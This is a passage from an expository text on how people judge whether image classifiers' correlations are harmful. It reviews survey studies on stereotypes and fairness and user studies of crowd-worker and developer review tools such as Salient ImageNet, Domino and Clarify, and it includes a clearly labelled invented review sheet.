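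A model that did well on these measures would save a lot of work. For example, it could do the first sorting of the ImageNet features that Neuhaus and colleagues' researcher spent 13 hours on. It might also raise considerations that a tired reviewer would miss. But even if it predicted every verdict correctly, it wouldn't have the standing to give one.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70 of 100 patients would accept a diagnostic classifier's reliance on age. The hospital still can't tell from the prediction whether a majority is enough, or whether the other 30 have a valid objection. They may be the oldest patients, whose illnesses the classifier misses more often. They can raise this with a doctor who approved the classifier, and the doctor is accountable for the decision.

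A hospital could still adopt a policy of following the model's predictions. The people who adopted it would be responsible for the results, and they would first have to choose whether the model should predict the judgement of radiologists, patients or the general public.

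## Whether people agree on which associations are harmful

Who decides would hardly matter if radiologists, patients and the general public all objected to the same correlations. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how far people agree about gender stereotypes in object recognition, which lets someone search a phone's photographs for "oven". (This Wang is not Bell's co-author.) A classifier that has linked ovens with women may report ovens in pictures of women where there are none. Participants mostly judged errors of this kind, which the researchers pointed out to them. These judgments don't show whether reviewers would notice the pattern by themselves.

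### Which objects people see as stereotypes

The first study used the 80 types of object labelled in MS-COCO. Forty men and 40 women in the United States said whether objects were stereotypically associated with men, with women or with neither. About 20 people judged each object. For 13 of the objects, more than half of those people reported a stereotype. These included handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody reported a stereotype for 18 others, such as carrots, traffic lights and keyboards.

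Earlier researchers found that a classifier exaggerated the link between keyboards and men, and counted this as evidence that it reproduced stereotypes. They had assumed that the link was a stereotype, but all 20 judges said it was not. With so few judges, as many as 14% of similar people could still see a stereotype, but that would be a small minority.

People who agreed that an object was a stereotype still disagreed about whether it was harmful. Of the objects linked to women that Wang and colleagues used in their next experiment, participants had rated the oven the most harmful and the hair dryer the least. In their written explanations of why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of the reasons were that it shuts people out of something and 26% that it confines them to something. Participants gave both kinds of reason for the stereotype linking dining tables to women. One worried that people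 would look down on a man who cooks dinner, and another that women would be expected to cook it. When participants said which sex a stereotype harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men named women 67% of the time, though the samples were too small to be sure of that difference.

The researchers then repeated the survey with 120 new participants and the 600 object types in Open Images, a larger collection. A majority called 249 of them stereotypes, or 42%, compared with 16% in the earlier survey. Only about ten people judged each object, so chance had more influence. If 40% of the public sees an object as a stereotype, a majority of ten randomly chosen people will still call it a stereotype about one time in six.

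Wang and colleagues also compared these answers with "bias amplification", a statistic that measures how much a classifier exaggerates the correlations in its training data. People had called 124 of the 249 highest-scoring Open Images objects stereotypes, while a random selection of 249 would have included about 103. The statistic did better on MS-COCO, identifying 7 of the 13, but it linked ovens, wine glasses and potted plants to men, whereas the participants linked all three to women. A developer who reduced bias amplification for ovens could therefore end up with a classifier that wrongly detects ovens in more pictures of women, which is the error people object to.

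### Changed minds and hurt feelings

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is what people feel when they see the error, such as distress or shame.

To look for pragmatic harm, the researchers showed 600 people a page of image search results and asked them to imagine that it came from their own phone. Each page had eight pictures, five correct and three wrong. For one group, the search term was "oven" and the three wrong pictures showed women, which reinforces the stereotype. For a second group, the wrong pictures showed men, which violates it. A third group saw the same pictures as the first, but the search term was "bowl", which has no gender stereotype. All five correct pictures showed both an oven and a bowl, so they were correct for either term.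 Other participants saw hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object. The wrong pictures were taken from a classifier's real mistakes.

Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also tagged and captioned pictures, a task that many online participants do for pay and that produces training data for classifiers. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any measure.

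Such errors may still affect what people think. In earlier experiments, gender-biased search results slightly changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Each participant in this study saw three errors on one page, while someone who uses a photo app for years might see thousands. Participants had also spent their lives exposed to the idea that women cook, so three more examples may have added little. Wang and colleagues think long-term observation would be a better way to find these effects.

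Two studies found experiential harm. In the first, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In the later one, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 Open Images objects, 20 of which had no gender stereotype. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that reinforce a stereotype than the errors in the first column.

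| Compared with | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors | 100 | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Stereotype-violating errors | 100 | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Neutral errors | 300 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Stereotype-violating errors | 300 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently objected more to errors that reinforced a stereotype, but the difference was small, at most one point on a ten-point scale. Each participant rated every type of error, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and expressed an opinion about sexism instead of a feeling. Such opinions would still be evidence about which errors people find unacceptable.

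Men and women disagreed about which error is worse (last row). Averaged over all 300 participants, the difference was only 0.04 points, so someone who saw only that average would have concluded that people don't care which sex the classifier gets wrong.

### Lipstick on a man

To find out why men objected to errors that violate a stereotype, Wang and colleagues separated the 13 stereotyped objects that a person can wear, such as lipstick, from the other 27. For objects that people can't wear, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, and men rated them about the same. For wearable objects, the ratings shifted towards violations being worse, by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women. Men therefore rated a violation such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man about one point worse than lipstick wrongly detected on a woman, while women rated it about 0.2 points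 worse.

This analysis was exploratory, and the team sorted the objects by hand. Four of the 13 objects were men's items, such as ties and suits, so the figures also include ties wrongly detected on women. The study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from lipstick and similar items alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that men may feel such errors threaten their masculinity, or that their reaction may reflect hostility towards transgender people. If so, they argue, developers should give these complaints less weight, because acting on them would accommodate intolerance. Developers therefore can't rely only on reported harm to decide which errors to reduce.

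That conclusion seems right, since people can be sincerely distressed by something they have no good claim to be spared. But it means someone has to decide whose reports count less, and why. Discounting reports by motive is awkward because these studies didn't measure motives. A man might dislike the lipstick error because he expects other people to mock him, even if he doesn't share their prejudice. A developer could instead give women's reports more weight because gender stereotypes have harmed women more. This avoids guessing at motives, but it also discounts a man who is tired of software that associates kitchens with women. For the wearable objects, even ignoring men's reports altogether would not clearly change which error is rated worse, since women leaned slightly the same way.

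It may be better to decide whether to act on a complaint by considering how doing so would affect other people. A classifier that is more reluctant to report lipstick on men will make fewer of the errors that men dislike, but it will also miss lipstick on more of the men who wear it. The developer can measure how many more it misses without knowing why anybody complained. Someone still has to decide how to weigh one man's embarrassment against another's exclusion from the search results, because the ratings don't settle that.

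The participants were online survey takers in the United States. The studies covered only gender, which the datasets recorded only as an annotator's impression of whether the person pictured was a man or a woman. Agreement might be higher or lower for associations with race, age or disability.

### Which evidence people accept in court

People could disagree about harm because they have different values or because they have different beliefs about the facts. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked 576 Americans whether a program that helps US judges decide whom to release on bail could fairly use each of ten kinds of information about a defendant, none of which was race or sex. The answers below come from the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's online job market.

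| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

The remaining answers were neutral. The consensus score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread:

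consensus = 1 + (Σ p · ln p) / ln 3

Here p is the share of people giving each answer (fair, neutral or unfair). The score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the three answers are equally common. For personality, the sum is 0.46 · ln 0.46 + 0.10 · ln 0.10 + 0.44 · ln 0.44, or about −0.95. Dividing by ln 3 (about 1.10) and adding 1 gives 0.14.

Only the first two items reached a high consensus. The other 380 participants, whom a survey company chose to resemble the US population, agreed even less.

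Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked people to rate eight properties of each item, including whether it was relevant to the decision, whether the police or court could assess it reliably, whether the defendant could change it, and whether it could cause the defendant to break bail. A simple formula used each person's ratings to predict whether that person would call the item fair. It was right 88% of the time, whereas always guessing "not unfair" would have been right 57% of the time. The same formula worked for most participants. The researchers concluded that people reason similarly about fairness but disagree about the properties, especially the causal ones.

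If that is correct, evidence could resolve many disputes. Two people who disagree about whether a bank's face check may rely on blinking might agree once they learn how many customers can't blink. But of these properties, relevance had by far the strongest influence, and calling something "relevant for making this decision" is close to calling it fair to use. Someone who thinks it's wrong to judge defendants by their friends may call the friends irrelevant for that reason. The formula would then predict one moral judgement from another. Asking about fairness in the same survey barely changed how people rated the properties, but they may form both opinions together even when asked about only one.

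The low agreement about causes also complicates causal fairness methods like the one by Kilbertus and colleagues, which need a graph of what influences what. People who disagree about whether a defendant's neighbourhood causes crime will draw different graphs before they consider which paths are fair.

New information can change people's answers. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a study in which people generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Support rose substantially when the researchers told them that including these attributes could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. People asked whether a medical image classifier may use sex could therefore answer differently if they are also told what happens to patients when it doesn't.

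### Differences between groups and countries

Opinions about harm also vary between groups of people, but the differences are often small. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups rated how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. For harm to themselves, a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This was the largest gap between ethnic groups. For harm to others, the probability was 0.53. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for harm to themselves and 0.52 for harm to others.

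The groups therefore overlap a great deal, and one member's opinion is a poor predictor of what the others in the group think. The wording of the question also matters. But in Wang and colleagues' study of 100 participants, people rated personal harm and harm to society nearly the same, so the narrowing may be specific to certain images or questions.

In *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) compared what people in Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States thought about software that draws conclusions from faces, and rejected the idea of a "common sense" way of classifying faces that matches a general human intuition. Even within one survey, people can give conflicting reasons. According to *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), some people excuse weak evidence because the conclusion is relevant to the decision, while others accept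 an irrelevant conclusion because the evidence seems good enough. Someone in the first group might let an employer use Guenzel and colleagues' personality scores despite their low accuracy, because personality matters at work.

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey in countries including Brazil, Cameroon, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The researchers found no validated questionnaire for measuring what people in different countries regard as cultural harm from AI, so they wrote their own. It combined standard questions, which allow comparison between countries, with open ones in which people could raise concerns specific to their culture.

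Other researchers avoid the problem by recruiting in one country. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied stories that 23 language models wrote in ten languages and found 1,580 associations between personal characteristics, such as being Jewish and working in finance. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4.

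Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country because they expected people from different cultures to disagree so much that the ratings would be meaningless. This made the results consistent partly by leaving out the people most likely to disagree. Nearly 90% of the raters were White, so a panel of eight included, on average, fewer than one person who wasn't. British raters may also miss an insult that is obvious to a Hindi or Arabic speaker. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their count of harmful associations as a minimum.

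The 23 models also rated the associations. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the people's was 0.62, so current models predict this panel's judgements moderately well. But the models rated associations involving gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those involving age, religion, income or education as less harmful. The models' ratings also agreed with one another more than people's did, so a developer who replaced a human panel with several models would underestimate how much people disagree.

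### What a majority vote leaves out

Developers usually need one label per item, so they take the majority or median of the annotators' answers. This works well for questions like "Is there a cow in the picture?", where a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake. But an annotator who disagrees with the others about whether an association is harmful may be someone it harms.

Suppose that 80% of women and 10% of men consider an error harmful. If w is the share of women on the panel, the share of the panel that objects is

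0.80 · w + 0.10 · (1 − w)

If the panel has equal numbers of men and women, 45% of annotators object to the association and the majority labels it "benign". If women make up more than about 57% of the panel, the majority labels it "harmful". No annotator's opinion has changed, so whoever recruited the panel has in effect decided the outcome. A group that makes up 5% of the panel can't win such a vote without votes from other annotators, even if all its members object.

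Giving every group a veto would go too far the other way, because almost any association will offend someone, and some complaints, possibly including the one about lipstick, deserve less weight. Developers can at least keep the full distribution of answers, broken down by group where there are enough responses, so that whoever decides can see, for example, that 45% of respondents objected and which groups they belonged to.

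The breakdown is more useful if it includes people's reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should investigate a lack of consensus instead of averaging it away. In their surveys, for example, some participants linked cows with women only because "cow" is an insult, which is weak evidence about whether a classifier that finds cows in fields will hurt anyone. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asks annotators how harmful an image is to them, how harmful others would find it, and why, and lets them answer that they didn't understand the image. A developer can clear up a misunderstanding by rewriting the question, and may be able to settle a factual dispute with a test. If annotators understand the image and accept the same facts but still disagree, recruiting more of them will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.

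## Review by developers and crowd workers

People can judge a correlation only if they understand what the classifier relies on, and they can't learn this from a network's internal numbers. Researchers therefore show reviewers photographs, heatmaps or groups of errors and ask questions about them. For everyday images, the reviewers are usually developers or crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for a few cents each. Their answers depend heavily on what they are shown and how the questions are worded.

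### Sorting features at scale

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers sort the features a network uses into parts of the object and everything else.

1. They took a ResNet-50 trained, like Neuhaus and colleagues' network, to resist tiny manipulations of its input. Its second-to-last layer produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and each number counts as a feature.
2. For each class, they calculated how much each feature contributes to the class's score and kept the top five:

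   importance = (feature's average value on images the network assigns to the class) × (feature's weight for the class)

3. Workers saw the five images with the highest values of the feature. They also saw a heatmap for each image and a version in which software had exaggerated the feature. A second panel described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs.
4. Five workers judged each feature. They said whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence and gave a reason.
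5. A feature counted as "core" if most of them chose the main object, and as "spurious" if most chose one of the other two answers.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that this procedure uses 15 pictures per feature. Workers earned 10 cents a task and about $8 an hour, so each task took roughly 45 seconds.

Singla and Feizi covered only 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to save money, choosing those with unusually high or low accuracy. The 205 workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, with at least one in each of 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers marked all five features as spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) later added the remaining classes. In total, workers marked 630 of 5,000 features as spurious, in 357 classes.

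A judgement based on five images is useful only if the feature looks the same in others. To check this, Singla and Feizi took 65 images with high values for each spurious feature and showed workers the heatmaps for the five highest and the five lowest. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing. Singla and colleagues made the check harder by using 260 images per feature, and 96% of the core features passed, but only 87% of the spurious ones did.

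### What a majority of five can miss

A vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one. Suppose that each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Spurious features are fairly rare, which raises the share of false alarms among flagged features. If 100 of 1,000 features are spurious, the majority catches about 94 of them and wrongly flags about 52 of the other 900, so more than a third of the flagged features are false alarms. A developer can remove many of these with little extra work by sending only the flagged features to a new reviewer, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with their ImageNet features.

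Extra votes don't help when the wording of the question misleads all the workers in the same way. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog is still recognisable without them. They solved this by asking instead whether the feature was part of the object.

Even the improved question is about relevance, and workers never had to say whether using the feature would hurt anyone. The answer can also depend on the class. Singla and colleagues describe a feature, probably mountains, that is spurious for skis, marmots and the Alpine ibex but core for "valley" and "volcano". They also point out that a spurious feature can be useful. For example, a flame may be bright enough to hide the matchstick but still be good evidence that there is one.

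Whether a classifier's heavy reliance on a spurious feature is harmful depends on how the classifier will be used. Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on drakes (male ducks) by adding noise to the regions that workers had sorted. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered a spurious feature such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered part of the bird. Relying on the water is a serious fault only if the classifier has to recognise drakes away from it.

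The question can also let a harmful correlation through. If a hair-colour classifier uses gender as a clue, the heatmap might highlight the face, which most workers would presumably call part of the person. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss gender and race, because heatmaps and exaggerated images may not show them.

### Giving reviewers fewer features

Five features are also an incomplete summary of a last layer that uses 2,048. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one that uses far fewer. They kept the rest of the network and chose the new layer's weights, β, to minimise

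prediction error + λ · [ (1 − α)/2 · Σβ² + α · Σ|β| ]

The bracketed expression penalizes large weights, and its second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the balance between its two terms. On ImageNet, the penalty left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer still scored 69.8%, while the original layer fell to 58.5%. A reviewer who looks at the top ten features of an ordinary network therefore misses much of what determines its answers.

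Wong and colleagues tested whether people understood the layer with few features better than the ordinary one. They showed crowd workers five features that a network used for an unnamed class, drawn as computer-generated patterns with their weights, and asked them which of three photographs the network would score as most likely to belong to the class. Workers were right 63% of the time for the smaller layer and 36% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%.

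Workers did better when the right photograph showed the class (72%) than when it showed something else (57%). The second figure matters more for finding faults because it measures how well people predict the network's mistakes. Both figures come from a network trained to resist manipulation, and people may find the features of ordinary networks harder to interpret.

Wong and colleagues also used crowd workers to find correlations. Photographs of one class usually have many things in common, so the researchers looked for features that the network used for two classes and showed workers three photographs of each. Workers said whether all six shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings in each class. Their answers revealed that the network linked "ballplayer" to chain-link fences and "snorkel" to water. When the researchers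 edited a fence or water into photographs of other things, the network switched to the matching label. Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the layer with few features.

In another task, workers looked at misclassified photographs without knowing the correct label or the network's answer. They said the main feature behind the wrong answer was visible in the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. People can therefore often spot the feature behind a network's error once someone shows it to them.

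Wong and colleagues say they defined a correlation as spurious if the pattern belongs to the surroundings, because people can easily check this. That is a good reason to ask the question, but a developer shouldn't treat the answers as judgments about whether the correlation is harmful.

### Explanations in the hands of reviewers

Crowd workers in these studies judged features that researchers had already selected. A developer who receives a finished classifier has the harder task of noticing that something is wrong. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether common explanation methods help developers notice.

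They needed models whose faults they knew, so they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They then measured how often making the same addition to an image of another class made the model switch its prediction to the first class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every addition and class.

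For the user study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups, and told only one of the groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw one of the following:

- An attribution map, which marks the pixels that an explanation method credits for the answer. The method here, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel.
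- Concept scores, from a method called TCAV. Someone collects images that show a concept, such as floppy ears or stripes, and trains a simple program to recognise it from the model's internal numbers. The score shows how strongly the model's answer depends on that concept.
- The training images that had most influence on the model's answer.
- The model's predictions alone, as a control.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

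| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When people were not warned, none of the explanations led them to conclusively reject the faulty model. When they were warned, only the concept scores did, with a median of 2 compared with 4 for the control. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that current tools may not be reliable enough to find faults that nobody suspects.

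Among people without a warning, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The training images also lowered it for the normal model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Attribution maps and concept scores produced a one-point difference between the two models, the same difference that concept scores produced after a warning. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who had a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point higher than the normal one.

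Concept scores probably worked best after a warning because people then knew which score to look at. But the method is seriously limited, because someone must think of a concept and collect images of it before the model can be scored on it. In a separate test on X-rays, the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal that a model relied on a hospital tag. Concept scores also failed to detect reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly. Reviewers would therefore benefit from seeing a list of suspected correlations first, even if many of them were harmless.

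### Maps that raise false alarms

Attribution maps can also make a normal model look faulty. To measure this, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. They scored visual similarity on a standard measure that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones, and counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. A useful method would give high values for the faulty model and low values for the normal one.

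| Method | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

For dogs, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. The input gradient, the simplest of the four methods, marked it more clearly for the normal model. A reviewer who sees a bright patch on a tag could easily reject a good classifier. These numbers measure how similar the maps look and don't show how often people would make that mistake, but they are a good reason not to treat a map as proof that a model relies on a feature. Changing the tag and checking whether the model's answer changes is a better test.

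The maps can also miss real faults. When the faulty model relied on a blurred background in the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21. On images without the tag, maps from the faulty and normal models looked different, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods on hand X-rays. But a reviewer normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

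### Reading groups of errors

Reviewers can also examine the classifier's mistakes directly, after a method such as Domino has sorted them into slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such slices.

The researchers trained an ordinary network to detect objects in MS-COCO photographs and selected five types of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs. For each group, they described where the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write.

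The researchers then searched for new photographs that matched each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
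|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Students also found the slices from both methods easier to describe, but ease of description was a poor guide to whether the descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices.

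A misleading description can fit so well because these methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, and also 30% of giraffes behind fences. It will then make about 60 errors on 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences. If the software puts 20 of these errors in one slice, a reviewer will sensibly write "giraffes behind fences", and the description will fit all 20 photographs. But the reviewer would need the other 180 photographs to see that fences make no difference to the model's accuracy.

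Three students described each slice. All three descriptions had the same meaning for only 25% of the slices, including one of broccoli on pizza, and for 30% all three differed in meaning. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several explanations of the same slice, so disagreement isn't necessarily a problem at this stage. The team should then test them all, because a developer who collects thousands of photographs of giraffes behind fences because of a wrong explanation wastes time and money. Several students said they wanted to see more photographs, and one wanted to search the dataset to check how good a description was.

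### Tools for testing a description

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for correcting classifiers. The tool shows users the photographs of one class that a model got right next to those it got wrong, and users complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP then searches the collection for images that fit the phrase, and the user sees these images with a score for how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers. If the score is low, the user can try another phrase.

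The software can then use the phrase to retrain the classifier's last layer. It divides the training images of the class into those that match the phrase and those that don't, and minimises whichever average loss is larger:

max(loss on matching images, loss on the other images)

A classifier can't do well by this measure if it succeeds on one set and fails on the other.

In a user study, 26 non-experts tried Clarify on Waterbirds and on CelebA hair colours. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table uses each participant's best phrase.

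| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Average participant | Best participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.4% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, average | 96.0% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA, worst group | 31.1% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, average | 95.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% |

This is impressive for under three minutes' work, but the figures are optimistic because Lee and colleagues picked each person's best phrase by its worst-group accuracy after retraining. Calculating that requires group labels, which a developer often doesn't have. On Waterbirds, the average participant's phrase also lowered average accuracy by about 12 points. On CelebA, giving blond and non-blond people equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8% without any reviewer.

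A successful repair also doesn't prove that the description was right. Many participants wrote "men" for the hair-colour errors, the known problem. But for some participants, the phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy was "buns", "smiles" or "white backgrounds". These phrases may have happened to divide the images usefully. So the accuracy gains are better evidence for the retraining method than for the participants' understanding of the model.

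Participants also noticed that the classifier often failed on people with bleached or dark blond hair. The dataset's groups, which combine the standard labels for hair colour and gender, would not have shown this.

Lee and colleagues then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 faults. For example, a standard model recognised sliding doors in buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. When they tried Bias-to-Text on several of the same classes, many of its top keywords just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Retraining with its keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the difficult images, from 45.2% to 44.3%. Lee and colleagues still recommend such keywords as suggestions for human reviewers, which seems a sensible way to divide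 the work.

*DASH* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lets users guide the creation of artificial training images. Its screen shows a map of the images, heatmaps and a comparison of two trained classifiers. The comparison uses one colour for images whose classification went from wrong to right and another for those that went from right to wrong. This is useful because a single accuracy figure can hide that a repair helped some people and harmed others.

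Newer image generators can automate more of this work. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generate equal numbers of images for every group, train the classifier on them and then fine-tune it on real photographs. This worked about as well as leading methods for reducing bias, and better when the bias was severe. A person still has to define the groups, so the developer must identify the correlation first.

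People can also look for problems before anyone trains a classifier. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) describes an earlier procedure in which crowd workers look for unexpected patterns in a collection, such as aeroplanes that all face right. In the paper's own method, workers label images to check whether the collection has enough images of known groups, such as women. The open search is more useful for finding correlations nobody has thought of, while the coverage check gives a clearer answer when a developer already suspects that a group is missing.

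### A review sheet

These studies suggest showing reviewers one suspected correlation at a time, together with the evidence for it. The photographs should be a random sample that includes correct answers, so that reviewers don't mistake a collection of errors for a pattern. A test that changes the feature is more reliable than a heatmap. Reviewers should each write down a verdict before the group discusses it, because the group may otherwise settle on the first plausible explanation.

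The sheet below is an example for receding hairlines and grey hair. The 18.6% comes from Zhang and colleagues' classifier, but the clinic, the reviewers and all the other results are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and setting | A hair-loss clinic's website uses a visitor's photograph to say whether the hairline is receding, and suggests an appointment if it is. |
| Suspected correlation | The classifier uses grey hair as a sign of a receding hairline. |
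| Examples with and without the feature | Reviewers see 20 random photographs for each combination: receding and grey, receding and dark, full and grey, full and dark. Each photograph carries the classifier's answer. |
| Test of reliance | An editor darkens the hair in 200 photographs of grey-haired people with receding hairlines. The answer changes to "not receding" in 130 of them. As a control, the editor replaces one shade of grey with another, and the answer changes in 8. |
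| Groups affected | The classifier is right only 18.6% of the time for people with dark hair and receding hairlines. Only nine photographs in this group show women, too few for a separate figure. |
| Verdict | Harmful for this use, by four votes to one. |
| Reason | Most people who are starting to lose their hair still have dark hair. The website would tell many of them that nothing is wrong, and they might delay treatment. |
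| Dissent | One reviewer considers the correlation acceptable because visitors can book an appointment whatever the website tells them. Another voted "harmful" but also objects to the whole service, because it could make people anxious about their looks. |

The second objection would remain even if the classifier worked equally well for every hair colour, so the clinic should answer it separately instead of counting it as another vote for retraining. A photo archive that wanted to use the same classifier to find pictures of older men would need a new sheet, and its reviewers might reasonably call the correlation benign.

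## Review by medical experts

A crowd worker can tell that a ruler isn't part of a mole, but deciding whether a bluish-white haze over the mole is a sign of cancer takes medical training. Doctors have written criteria for such judgments. For melanoma, many use the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and an evolving appearance. A reviewer with such a list can ask whether a feature is evidence of the disease, as well as whether it is part of the mole.

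*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors' ink marks, like those in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-cancer example, raised the melanoma scores of a network certified for medical use. The network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The ink is a kind of evidence, because it means another doctor was worried, but it's useless to someone who wants an independent opinion.

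### Comparing a network's parts with a checklist

SemanticLens is software that compares the parts of a network with a list of valid and invalid concepts. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) mostly apply it to neurons, the units that each produce one of a layer's internal numbers.

1. For each neuron, the software finds the images that produce its highest values and crops them to the region that mattered. About 30 images per neuron were enough for ImageNet.
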